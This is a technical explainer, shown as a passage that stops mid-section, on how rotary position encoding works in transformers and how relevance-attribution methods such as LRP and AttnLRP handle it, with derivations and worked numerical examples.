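# Rotary Position Encoding and the Attribution of Relevance in Transformers

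## What do relevance methods measure, and how does a transformer know word order?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their central operation, self-attention, ignores the order of the tokens, so most designs include a position encoding, which is any method of giving the model each token's position in the sequence. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) does this by rotating certain vectors inside the network by angles proportional to position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma among the model families that use it.

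Relevance methods work backward from a model's output, assigning each input a share of it. People use them to check whether a model relied on the words it should have. Older position encodings add a vector to each token, and a relevance method can credit that vector like any other input. Rotary encoding instead rotates existing vectors, so the method has no separate position input to credit. Bakish and colleagues argue that relevance propagation for transformers has overlooked position entirely and that this makes its explanations worse. Whether they are right depends partly on what a relevance score is supposed to measure, which is not fully settled.

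### Self-attention

Every token starts out as an embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of layers that transform these vectors. Each layer contains a self-attention step and a small feed-forward network, each of which adds its output to its input. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. The original design also rescales this vector after every addition, an operation called layer normalization. The feed-forward network treats every position separately and identically, so only self-attention moves information between positions.

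It works as follows. Let xₘ be the vector at position m. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

qₘ = W_Q xₘ,  kₘ = W_K xₘ,  vₘ = W_V xₘ

The attention score between a query at position m and a key at position n is their dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length dₖ:

sₘₙ = qₘ · kₙ / √dₖ

A softmax then turns the scores for position m into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

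aₘₙ = exp(sₘₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sₘⱼ)

The output at position m is the weighted sum of the values, Σₙ aₘₙ vₙ. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the whole computation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes. Each layer of their model runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and its queries and keys are 64 numbers long.

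Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. The layer sets the score sₘₙ to minus infinity when n is greater than m, and the softmax turns that into a weight of zero.

### Why attention alone cannot read word order

Without a mask or position encoding, a self-attention layer gives each word the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". For example, if the query of "bites" has a score of 1 with the key of "dog", 0 with its own key and 2 with the key of "man", the attention weights are about 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The embeddings are the same three vectors in both sentences, so the scores, weights and values are also the same, and "bites" receives the same weighted sum. The same holds for "dog" and "man", so the layer's outputs for the two sentences differ only in order, and no later layer can recover who bit whom.

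*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) gives a short, general proof that self-attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Let Π be a matrix that reorders the tokens, A the matrix of attention weights for the original order, and V the matrix of values. Reordering the tokens reorders the rows and columns of the score matrix, and since the softmax acts on each row separately, the new weights are ΠAΠᵀ. The new values are ΠV. Because ΠᵀΠ is the identity, the new output ΠAΠᵀΠV equals ΠAV, which is the old output in the new order. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the argument by induction from one layer to a whole network.

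Cirrincione states the theorem for any transformer without a positional signal, which is too broad because the proof assumes that every token can attend to every other. A causal mask is fixed to positions and does not move with the tokens when their order changes, so equivariance fails for causal heads, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out.

How much word order a model can get from the causal mask alone depends on its number of layers. Suppose "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" each end with a full stop. With one layer, the full stop attends to the same three word embeddings in both sentences and ends up with the same vector. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves this limit for one-layer decoders, which cannot tell reordered queries apart when they produce the first token of an answer. With two layers, the first layer gives "bites" a different vector in each sentence, because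 "bites" attends only to itself and the word before it, which is "dog" in one and "man" in the other. In the second layer, that difference can reach the full stop's vector. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) concludes more generally that multi-layer causal models are sensitive to position without any explicit encoding.

A causal model can do nearly as well without a position encoding as with one. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares causal models of 1.3 billion parameters trained with and without encodings. The model without an encoding reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error for which lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors. Causal models without an encoding always did slightly worse in these experiments.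 Shuffling the tokens before a prediction raised the average loss of the model without an encoding from about 4 to about 11, so it was certainly using order. A model that fills in hidden words and attends in both directions, without a causal mask, fails when it has no encoding. Its perplexity was 147.18, against 4.06 with learned vectors.

### Adding a position vector

The oldest remedy in transformers is an additive encoding. Before the first layer, the model adds to each token's embedding E a vector P that depends only on the position:

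z = E + P

The first layer then takes z as its input. "Dog" is represented as E(dog) + P(1) in first place and E(dog) + P(3) in third place. These vectors give different queries, keys and values, which breaks the symmetry.

The vectors P can come from training or from a formula. A learned encoding is a table with one row per position, and training adjusts its entries along with the rest of the model. The sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues fills the table with sines and cosines instead. For a position pos and an embedding of length d, the entries come in pairs:

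P(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)),  P(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

With d = 4, position 1 has the vector (0.841, 0.540, 0.010, 1.000) and position 2 has (0.909, −0.416, 0.020, 1.000). The first two numbers change quickly from one position to the next, and the last two change slowly. Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because, for a given k, the same linear function turns the vector for any position pos into the vector for pos + k. They thought this would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by distance. In their tests, learned vectors did almost exactly as well.

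### From gradients to relevance propagation

An attribution assigns a number to each input of a model for one particular output. The output is usually a logit, the raw score a language model gives a candidate next token before the final softmax. The number for an input x is its relevance, r(x), and is supposed to be the share of the output that x accounts for.

Gradient times input is the simplest recipe. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output f with respect to that input:

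r(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's components. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so the method takes little compute. However, a slope describes only the effect of small changes. For example, if a unit outputs the smaller of x and 1, and x = 3, then the output is 1 and the slope is zero. Gradient times input therefore assigns x zero relevance, even though x is responsible for the output.

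Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole output as relevance and hands it backward one layer at a time, by a fixed rule for each kind of layer. The rules aim at conservation, the requirement that relevance sums to the same total at every layer. For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, the usual choice is the epsilon rule:

r(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · r(zⱼ)

Each output zⱼ is a sum, and the rule divides the output's relevance among the terms in proportion to their values. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero.

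A small example shows the arithmetic. Let x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and let the layer compute z₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 4 and z₂ = x₁ + 4x₂ = 6. The model's output is f = 2z₁ + 0.5z₂ = 8 + 3 = 11, so z₁ holds a relevance of 8 and z₂ a relevance of 3. With ε = 0 the rule gives:

| Input | Share of r(z₁) = 8 | Share of r(z₂) = 3 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 6/4 × 8 = 12 | 2/6 × 3 = 1 | 13 |
| x₂ = 1 | −2/4 × 8 = −4 | 4/6 × 3 = 2 | −2 |
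| Sum | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The total is still 11. The second input has negative relevance because on balance it lowered the output, and the first input's relevance is greater than the output because it offset that reduction.

Gradient times input gives the same answer here. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is 2·3 + 0.5·1 = 6.5, and 6.5 times 2 is 13. For x₂ the slope is 2·(−2) + 0.5·4 = −2, and the input is 1. This is no accident, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove. Suppose the relevance of each zⱼ is already its value times its slope, zⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ, which is trivially true at the output, where the slope is 1. Put this into the epsilon rule with ε = 0. The zⱼ in the denominator cancels, leaving

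r(xᵢ) = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the last step is the chain rule. As ε goes to zero, then, the epsilon rule on a linear layer becomes gradient times input.

The relevance of the inputs may not add up to the output, for two reasons. First, a nonzero ε absorbs some relevance. With ε = 0.1 in the layer above, the inputs receive 12.69 and −1.94, so about 0.24 of the 11 is lost. Second, a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its sum, takes a share. If z₁ has a bias of 1, it rises to 5 and f to 13, but x₁ and x₂ still receive 13 and −2, and the remaining 2 goes to the bias. Arras and colleagues note that the relevance of the input tokens adds up to the logit only if every bias in the model is zero, and suggest using this to check an implementation.

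If LRP and gradient times input agree on linear layers, they can differ only on nonlinear ones. For an activation function, which acts on one number at a time, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. For the unit that outputs the smaller of x and 1, LRP therefore assigns all the relevance to x, even when x is above 1 and gradient times input assigns it none. Attention multiplies one computed quantity by another, and it is much less obvious which rule to use for such products.

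### How to tell whether an attribution is right

Conservation alone is a weak test. A rule that gave the whole logit to the first token of every text would pass it. The more important property is faithfulness, which is how well an attribution matches what the model relies on.

A perturbation test is the common way to check whether an attribution identifies the inputs a model needs. The tester removes inputs one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records how the output changes. Suppose a classifier rates "a truly wonderful film" as 90% likely to be positive. If removing "wonderful" lowers the rating to 50% and removing "a" leaves it unchanged, an attribution that ranks "wonderful" first has found a word the model needed, while one that ranks "a" first has not. The test can also start from an empty input and restore the most relevant tokens first, in which case the output should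 recover early. Averaging the resulting curves over many texts gives each method a score.

Such a score is indirect evidence, because a text with half its words missing is unlike most of what the model saw in training, and this may cause some of the change in output. How tokens are removed also matters, especially for questions about position, because deleting a token moves every later token one place earlier, while overwriting it with a blank leaves them where they are.

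Testers accept this because in most cases they have no correct answer to compare with. Human judgments of which words are important show what a person would have used, but the model may have used something else. A deeper difficulty is that multiplication doesn't determine how to divide relevance between its inputs. When a model multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, setting either input to zero removes the entire output. Shares of 3 and 3 add up to 6, but so do shares of 6 and 0. The same difficulty applies to a rotated query, which is the product of a matrix and a vector.

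For some tasks, we nearly know which tokens should be relevant. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The correct form depends on the verb's subject, and by their account each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number in between, which makes lucky guesses harder. Using only sentences that the model got right, they counted how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, a model with RoPE, gradient times input scored 36.5%, compared with 24.1% for random scores. A standard version of LRP scored 69.0%, and AttnLRP, a variant with its own rules for attention, scored 88.4%. On the small GPT-2 model, standard LRP did better than AttnLRP, 73.8% to 70.5%, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Even this benchmark relies on the assumption that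 a model which picks the right verb form does so by using the subject. It also shows only which token should matter, not how much relevance that token's position should receive.

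## How does rotary position encoding work?

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, derived rotary encoding from a condition on the attention score. They wanted the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n to depend on the two token vectors and the offset m − n, but not on m and n separately:

f_q(xₘ, m) · f_k(xₙ, n) = g(xₘ, xₙ, m − n)

Here f_q and f_k are the functions that turn a token's vector and position into a query and a key. Under this condition, two neighboring words get the same score at the start of a text as they do a thousand tokens later, as long as their vectors don't change.

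An additive encoding does not guarantee that the dot product of a query and a key depends on their positions, m and n, only through the offset m − n. When the query and the key are both computed from sums of the form E + P, their dot product expands into four terms, which pair content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The positions m and n enter through separate vectors. Earlier relative encodings mostly replaced or dropped terms in this expansion. Su and colleagues instead solved for functions f_q and f_k that satisfy the offset condition.

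All scores below leave out the division by √dₖ, which rescales every score by the same factor.

### The solution in two dimensions

Suppose queries and keys have only two components. A pair (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + ib, which has a length and an angle. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. The dot product of two pairs is the real part of the product of one number and the conjugate of the other. Taking the conjugate flips the sign of the angle.

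Let q = W_Q xₘ and k = W_K xₙ be the query and key before position is encoded, with lengths |q| and |k| and angles α_q and α_k. After encoding, the query at position m has length L_q(m) and angle A_q(m), and the key at position n has length L_k(n) and angle A_k(n). Su and colleagues require the whole complex product, not only its real part, to depend on position only through the offset m − n. The product has length L_q(m)·L_k(n) and angle A_q(m) − A_k(n), so each must be a function of m − n.

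When m = n, the offset is zero, just as it is when both tokens stand at position 0, where the encoding changes nothing. This gives two equations:

L_q(m)·L_k(m) = |q|·|k|

A_q(m) − A_k(m) = α_q − α_k

The simplest way to satisfy the first condition is to keep the lengths of queries and keys unchanged. Alternatively, queries could grow by some factor at each position while keys shrink by the same factor. But if queries and keys go through the same function, as they do in *Rotary Embeddings*, EleutherAI's blog post rederiving the method, the lengths have to stay constant, because using the same vector as both query and key gives L(m)² = |q|².

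The second equation rearranges to A_q(m) − α_q = A_k(m) − α_k. The left side involves only the query's content and the right side only the key's, so both must equal an angle φ(m) that depends on position alone. When the key is one position before the query, the offset is always 1, so A_q(m+1) − A_k(m) cannot depend on m, and neither can φ(m+1) − φ(m). The angle therefore grows by the same amount θ at every position, and since φ(0) = 0, φ(m) = mθ.

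Encoding position m thus means turning the vector by the angle mθ. In complex form, with k* for the conjugate of k:

f_q(xₘ, m) = q·e^(imθ),  f_k(xₙ, n) = k·e^(inθ)

score = Re[q·k*·e^(i(m−n)θ)]

The same operation on ordinary vectors is multiplication by a rotation matrix, written here with a semicolon between its two rows:

R(m) = [cos mθ, −sin mθ; sin mθ, cos mθ]

### Why only the offset matters

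The matrix form gives a short proof of the offset property. Transposing R(m) swaps the two sine entries, which turns it into a rotation by −mθ. Multiplying it by R(n) gives, in the top row,

cos mθ cos nθ + sin mθ sin nθ = cos (n−m)θ

−cos mθ sin nθ + sin mθ cos nθ = −sin (n−m)θ

and the bottom row works out in the same way as sin (n−m)θ and cos (n−m)θ. These are the entries of R(n−m), so

R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n−m)

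The attention score follows directly:

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n−m)k

Each token's rotation depends on its own absolute position, yet the absolute positions cancel when the query meets the key.

Take q = (2, 1), k = (1, 2) and a rotation of 30 degrees per position. Without rotation, the score is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the query turns by 150 degrees and the key by 90:

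R(5)q = (−2.232, 0.134),  R(3)k = (−2, 1)

The score is 4.464 + 0.134 = 4.598. If the query moves to position 12 and the key to position 10, the query makes a full turn back to (2, 1), and the key turns by 300 degrees to (2.232, 0.134). Both rotated vectors differ from those at positions 5 and 3, but their dot product is still 4.598.

Both vectors have length √5, and before rotation the key's angle is 36.87 degrees ahead of the query's. Each step of offset turns the query 30 degrees further relative to the key, so the score at any offset is 5 cos(36.87° − 30° × offset).

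| Offset m − n | Angle from query to key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.87° | 4 |
| 1 | 6.87° | 4.964 |
| 2 | −23.13° | 4.598 |
| 4 | −83.13° | 0.598 |
| 6 | −143.13° | −4 |

The score is highest near offset 1, where the rotation almost cancels the original angle between the two vectors, and the pattern repeats every 12 positions. The score depends on direction as well as distance. In a model without a causal mask, a key can also come one position after the query, and that offset of −1 gives a score of only 1.964.

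Suppose the same word occurs one place back and four places back, with the key (1, 2) each time. Without rotation, the two copies have equal scores and receive equal attention weight. Rotation changes the scores to 4.964 for the nearer copy and 0.598 for the farther one. If these are the only two tokens in the softmax, their weights are 0.987 and 0.013.

### Many pairs at different speeds

Real queries and keys have far more than two components. Su and colleagues divide the d components of a head's query or key into d/2 pairs and rotate each pair separately. R(m) becomes a matrix with the 2 × 2 rotations along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

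R(m) = diag(R₁(m), R₂(m), …)

The i-th block rotates by mθᵢ, and the angles per position follow a fixed rule:

θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d),  i = 1, 2, …, d/2

The proof above applies to every block, so R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n−m) still holds. The score is now a sum over pairs, where |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the i-th pairs and αᵢ is the angle from one to the other before rotation:

score = Σᵢ |qᵢ|·|kᵢ|·cos(αᵢ − (m−n)θᵢ)

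These are the frequencies of the sinusoidal encoding. With d = 4, they are 1 and 0.01 radians per position, and R(1) contains the same two sines and two cosines that the sinusoidal encoding adds to the token at position 1.

Computing the rotation takes little work, because most of the matrix is zeros. A program multiplies the vector elementwise by a list of cosines. It then rearranges a copy of the vector, flips some of the signs, multiplies the copy elementwise by a list of sines, and adds the two results. Implementations differ in which components they pair. Su and colleagues pair adjacent components, while EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX code pairs each component in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. A model can learn the same functions either way, since switching conventions only reorders the rows of W_Q and W_K, but anyone who tracks a single pair through a model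 needs to know which convention it uses.

*A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for one-dimensional sequences, rotating separate pairs of dimensions is as general as rotating all d dimensions together. The paper starts with a general rotation exp(pA) for position p, where A is a learned matrix with Aᵀ = −A. A suitable change of coordinates splits this into rotations in independent planes, each with its own speed. In the dot product of query and key, the coordinate changes between the two rotations cancel, and training can absorb the remaining ones into W_Q and W_K. The result is RoPE with learned frequencies, which van de Geijn and colleagues call one of the most general solutions for one-dimensional data. The proof covers only rotations, so it does not rule out encodings that also change the vectors' lengths. It also assumes learned frequencies,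 whereas most models fix theirs in advance.

In the same work, van de Geijn and colleagues question whether RoPE succeeds because it depends on the offset. They built a variant for images that rotates by horizontal and vertical position in a way that breaks this dependence, and it learned as well as variants that preserve the dependence. They tested this only in vision.

### Fast pairs, slow pairs and distance

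The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, so it makes a full turn in just over six tokens. The slowest pair takes about 58,000 tokens to make a full turn in Google's Gemma 7B, which has 256-component queries, with the default base of 10,000. Moving a key from offset 1 to offset 4 therefore turns the fastest pair by 172 degrees and the slowest by about 0.02 degrees.

In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how Gemma 7B uses these speeds. A pair can contribute at most |qᵢ|·|kᵢ| to the score, so they measured the average length of each pair over ten quotations from Shakespeare. The slow pairs were much longer in every layer. The researchers suspect that the model uses slow pairs to match content, since changing the distance by a few tokens hardly affects their rotation. The fast pairs were prominent in a few heads that attend purely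 by position. In the first layer, one such head attends from each token to itself, and another attends to the previous token.

A simple previous-token head can use the same vector for every key and that vector, turned back by one step, for every query. After rotation, each query lines up exactly with the key one place before it, and the fast pairs misalign with every other key. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without position encoding cannot produce this pattern. If a text repeats one token, all its keys are the same, and such a head cannot single out the previous one.

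Position still affects the slow pairs. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a pair would make just over two full turns across the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 accepts, so two vectors with matching content could end up pointing in opposite directions. Llama 3 slows these pairs further by using a base of 500,000. Barbero and colleagues instead stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. In 2-billion-parameter Gemma models trained from scratch, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.463 with ordinary RoPE to 4.441, compared with 4.859 for a model with no rotation at all. On a second dataset, the gain over ordinary RoPE was below 0.001. It is safer to conclude only that the slowest rotations were unnecessary at the 8,000-token length they tested.

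Su and colleagues presented a decline of the score with distance as one of RoPE's advantages, arguing that distant tokens should be less connected. They proved a decline only for an upper bound on the size of the score. The bound is the product of a factor that depends on content and a factor that depends only on distance and falls as the distance grows. The score itself can rise or fall within the bound. In the running example, it rises from 4 to 4.964 between offsets 0 and 1.

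Barbero and colleagues give two further reasons to reject the claim that scores simply decay with distance. For any query and any chosen distance, they construct a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. They also show that if the components of q and k are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. The spread of scores around zero doesn't shrink with distance either, because rotating such a vector leaves its distribution unchanged. The decline appeared in their simulation when every component of q and k was 1, because the two vectors then start out aligned and rotation can only move them out of alignment.

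*HoPE* (2024) reports that attention in trained models falls off with distance only locally and is U-shaped over the whole text. A low score for a distant token therefore depends on the particular query and key as well as the distance between them.

### What the rotation leaves alone

Rotation does not change the length of a vector. Setting m = n in the identity above gives R(m)ᵀR(m) = R(0), which leaves every vector unchanged. In the example, (2, 1) and (−2.232, 0.134) both have length √5. Position can therefore affect a score only through the angles within each pair.

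Rotary position encoding rotates the queries and keys but not the values. The rotation affects how much weight a token receives, but the vector being weighted is still W_V xₙ. The rotation also does not directly change the residual stream, because each head computes its queries and keys from the stream, rotates them, and uses them only to take dot products. "Dog" therefore enters the first layer as the same vector at every position.

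Every layer has to rotate its own queries and keys because the rotation isn't carried forward from earlier layers. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that RoPE applies the rotation after the matrices W_Q and W_K, whereas an additive encoding is applied before them. Positional information can still enter the residual stream through the attention weights and through mechanisms unrelated to the rotation, such as the causal mask.

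### Multiplying content by position

In the first layer of a transformer with an additive encoding, the score is a sum. Moving a key token replaces its position vector, which changes the score by the same amount whatever the word. With RoPE, the change depends on the word. For q = (2, 1) and k = (1, 2), moving the key from offset 1 to offset 4 lowers the score from 4.964 to 0.598. For the key (−1, 2), the same move raises it from 2.5 to 4.33.

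RoPE makes certain attention patterns easy to produce. Lou and Xu (2026), in *CRoPE*, describe a task in which the token "next" should attend one place ahead and the token "nexnext" two places ahead. With RoPE, a single layer can do this by giving every key the same vector and turning the query by one step for "next" and two for "nexnext". A single layer with an additive encoding can also do the task if texts have a maximum length, so Lou and Xu go too far in calling it impossible for such a layer. A head could give a large bonus to both of the next two positions, then favor earlier positions for "next" and later ones for "nexnext". This solution is much clumsier because the bonus would have to grow with the length of the text.

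Gu, Chen and colleagues tested whether the product helps in training in *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025). They trained six-layer decoders with different encodings on two artificial tasks. In one, each sequence contained two trigger words, and the model had to classify the distance between them, which requires combining the words' identities with their positions. The model with RoPE learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, 92.64%, followed by the model with additive position vectors. The model without an encoding reached only 3.51%, although such models perform nearly as well as those with an encoding on ordinary text.

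The other task was to count trigger words regardless of position. RoPE reached 69.43% accuracy, and the model without a position encoding reached 77.69%. Gu and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. They say in the introduction that RoPE underperforms when position is irrelevant, which the accuracies support, but they say in their discussion of the training curves that it performs strongly.

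Gu and colleagues then switched off one head at a time in the models trained on the distance task. With RoPE, removing one particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy by about 60%, and removing any other made almost no difference. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. The pattern did not appear in models without a position encoding, or in models with RoPE trained on the counting task. Applying RoPE to only one or two heads was enough for nearly full accuracy on the distance task. When they also added position vectors to the input, the pattern disappeared from the first layer but came back in deeper ones.

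Gu and colleagues argue that multiplying content by position inherently concentrates the use of position in one head, because a small early advantage for that head grows exponentially as gradients pass back through the layers. Their proof depends on idealized assumptions about early training, and their experiments used small models, each trained on a single task. Barbero and colleagues found several positional heads in Gemma 7B, two of them in its first layer, so a large language model does not necessarily concentrate its use of position in one head.

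One design, used in DeepSeek-V3, avoids the pattern by rotating only part of each query and key. Every head then adds the scores from the rotated and unrotated parts. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the design reached 88.34% on the distance task and 97.41% on the counting task, and no single head was indispensable.

### Which models use it

Early comparisons favored RoPE by a modest margin. EleutherAI trained language models of about 1.4 billion parameters with different position encodings. The rotary model reached a perplexity of 8.784, compared with 9.234 for a learned bias for each distance and 9.393 for learned position vectors. EleutherAI estimated that rotation added only 1–3% to the running time.

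*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes RoPE as now the most common position encoding strategy for both standard multi-head attention and grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory by having several heads share their keys and values. Besides Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the model families that use RoPE include GPT-NeoX and Google's PaLM, according to *Of All StrIPEs* (2025). *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

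## What do existing relevance rules do when they reach the rotation?

Rotary encoding does not change the value vectors, so the rotation affects an attention head's output only through the attention weights. A relevance method therefore has to handle the rotation only if it assigns some relevance to those weights. Of the two main extensions of LRP to attention, the first assigns them none and the second assigns them half.

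### Relevance through the values only

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, began by showing where gradient times input goes wrong in a transformer. In an attention head, a token's vector affects the output both as a value and through the scores, and the slopes count both routes. If the scores and the token vectors average zero under the attention weights, the relevance of the head's inputs differs from that of its output by

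2 Σₘ Covₘ(s, x) · ∂f/∂oₘ

Here oₘ = Σₙ aₘₙvₙ is the head's output at position m, and Covₘ is the covariance between scores and token vectors under the attention weights of position m. The formula leaves out W_V, which Ali and colleagues handle as a separate linear layer. The query and key sides each contribute one covariance. Since the layer computes its scores from the same token vectors, the covariance is unlikely to be zero.

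Layer normalization breaks conservation more severely. Doubling its input hardly changes its output, so the slope in the direction of the input is close to zero. If the input has variance Var and the divisor includes a small constant ε, the layer passes on only a fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance. When Var is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, this is about one millionth.

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer with weights aₘₙ, and the epsilon rule applies. Writing p for a component of the vectors and leaving out ε,

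r(vₙₚ) = Σₘ [aₘₙvₙₚ / oₘₚ] · r(oₘₚ)

Queries and keys receive no relevance. Implementing this takes a few calls that stop gradients from passing through the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization. Ordinary gradient times input then gives the relevance scores. Ali and colleagues report that this outperformed existing methods on most of their tasks, which included sentiment classification and predicting whether a molecule binds to an enzyme.

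Relevance never reaches the rotation under this rule, but the rotation still affects how much each token receives. In the earlier example, where the same word occurs one place back and four places back, the nearer copy receives 98.7% of the head's relevance and the farther one 1.3% if their values are the same. The difference comes entirely from position, yet the method assigns all of the relevance to the words.

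The rule also can't explain why a head attended where it did, because that depends on the queries and keys. Several later methods have the same limitation. ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues compare with LRP, holds attention weights constant, as do attribution graphs for language models.

### Relevance through the softmax as well

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) set out in *AttnLRP* to propagate relevance through the whole attention computation. Previous attempts were numerically unstable or failed to conserve relevance in matrix products. AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule for linear layers in language models and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions and normalization. Its new rules are for products and the softmax.

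For a product of N factors, the uniform rule gives each factor 1/N of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule in two ways. One uses the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing a joint payoff. The calculation starts with every factor at zero, switches the factors on one at a time, and averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. For 2 × 3 = 6, the factor switched on last contributes 6 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 3.

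A matrix product is a sum of such products. AttnLRP applies the epsilon rule to the sum and the uniform rule to each term, which for the head's output gives

r(aₘₙ) = Σₚ [aₘₙvₙₚ / (2oₘₚ + ε)] · r(oₘₚ)

r(vₙₚ) = Σₘ [aₘₙvₙₚ / (2oₘₚ + ε)] · r(oₘₚ)

Half of the relevance goes to the values, and half goes to the attention weights and on to the softmax. The softmax rule is

r(sₘₙ) = sₘₙ · (r(aₘₙ) − aₘₙ Σⱼ r(aₘⱼ))

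This is gradient times input for the softmax, as Arras and colleagues point out, and it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss of relevance. They argue that a softmax over N tokens outputs 1/N for each token even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a built-in bias, and that a bias in a linear layer also absorbs relevance. The matrix-product rule then applies again to the scores and splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. Finally, the epsilon rule takes these shares through W_Q and W_K to the residual stream.

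Suppose, for example, a head with the query (2, 1) attends to two tokens, again with a rotation of 30 degrees per position and no division by √dₖ. The first token has the key (1, 2) at offset 2 and a score of 4.598. The second has the key (−1, 2) at offset 4 and a score of 4.330. The values are single numbers, 4 for the first token and 1 for the second. The output is then about 2.70, and we set its relevance to the same number.

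| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.567 | 0.433 | 1 |
| Relevance of the value | 1.133 | 0.217 | 1.350 |
| Relevance of the attention weight | 1.133 | 0.217 | 1.350 |
| Relevance of the score | 1.694 | −1.595 | 0.099 |

Only 0.099 of the 1.350 relevance that enters the softmax from above reaches the scores. The first score has positive relevance because raising it shifts attention toward the larger value, and the second has negative relevance because raising it shifts attention away from that value.

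Under the rule, adding 10 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged but changes the relevances of the scores to 5.377 and −5.278. Their sum is still 0.099. The amounts passed on to the queries and keys therefore depend partly on a quantity that has no effect on the model's output.

AttnLRP nevertheless did well in perturbation tests. Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the curves for removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger area is better. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on movie reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, scored 1.72 and 7.85, and gradient times input scored 0.12 and 0.18. On questions with known answers in the text, AttnLRP's most relevant token fell within the answer 96% of the time for Mixtral 8x7b, compared with 50%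 for CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%.

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its expert layers, which contain an additional softmax, and its feed-forward networks, which multiply computed quantities together. The methods also treat those layers differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sending relevance through the queries and keys, where the rotation is applied.

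Later work has mostly kept AttnLRP's rules and made them easier to use. Arras and colleagues showed that a modified form of gradient times input computes them in an ordinary backward pass, which is simpler and faster than the original implementation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to measure how strongly a forecasting model relies on each input. Bakish and colleagues keep AttnLRP's rules for content and add relevance for position.

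### The rotation as a fixed matrix

The main text of *AttnLRP* has no separate rule for rotary encoding. The obvious choice is to treat the rotation as another linear layer. At a given position m, R(m) is a matrix of fixed cosines and sines, so R(m)q is linear in q and the epsilon rule applies.

In the running example, q = (2, 1), k = (1, 2) and the score at offset 2 is 4.598. We set the score's relevance equal to its value and trace all of it to the query, without yet applying AttnLRP's equal split between query and key. The score is the sum of two products, one for each coordinate of the rotated vectors, so each rotated coordinate of the query receives relevance equal to its product.

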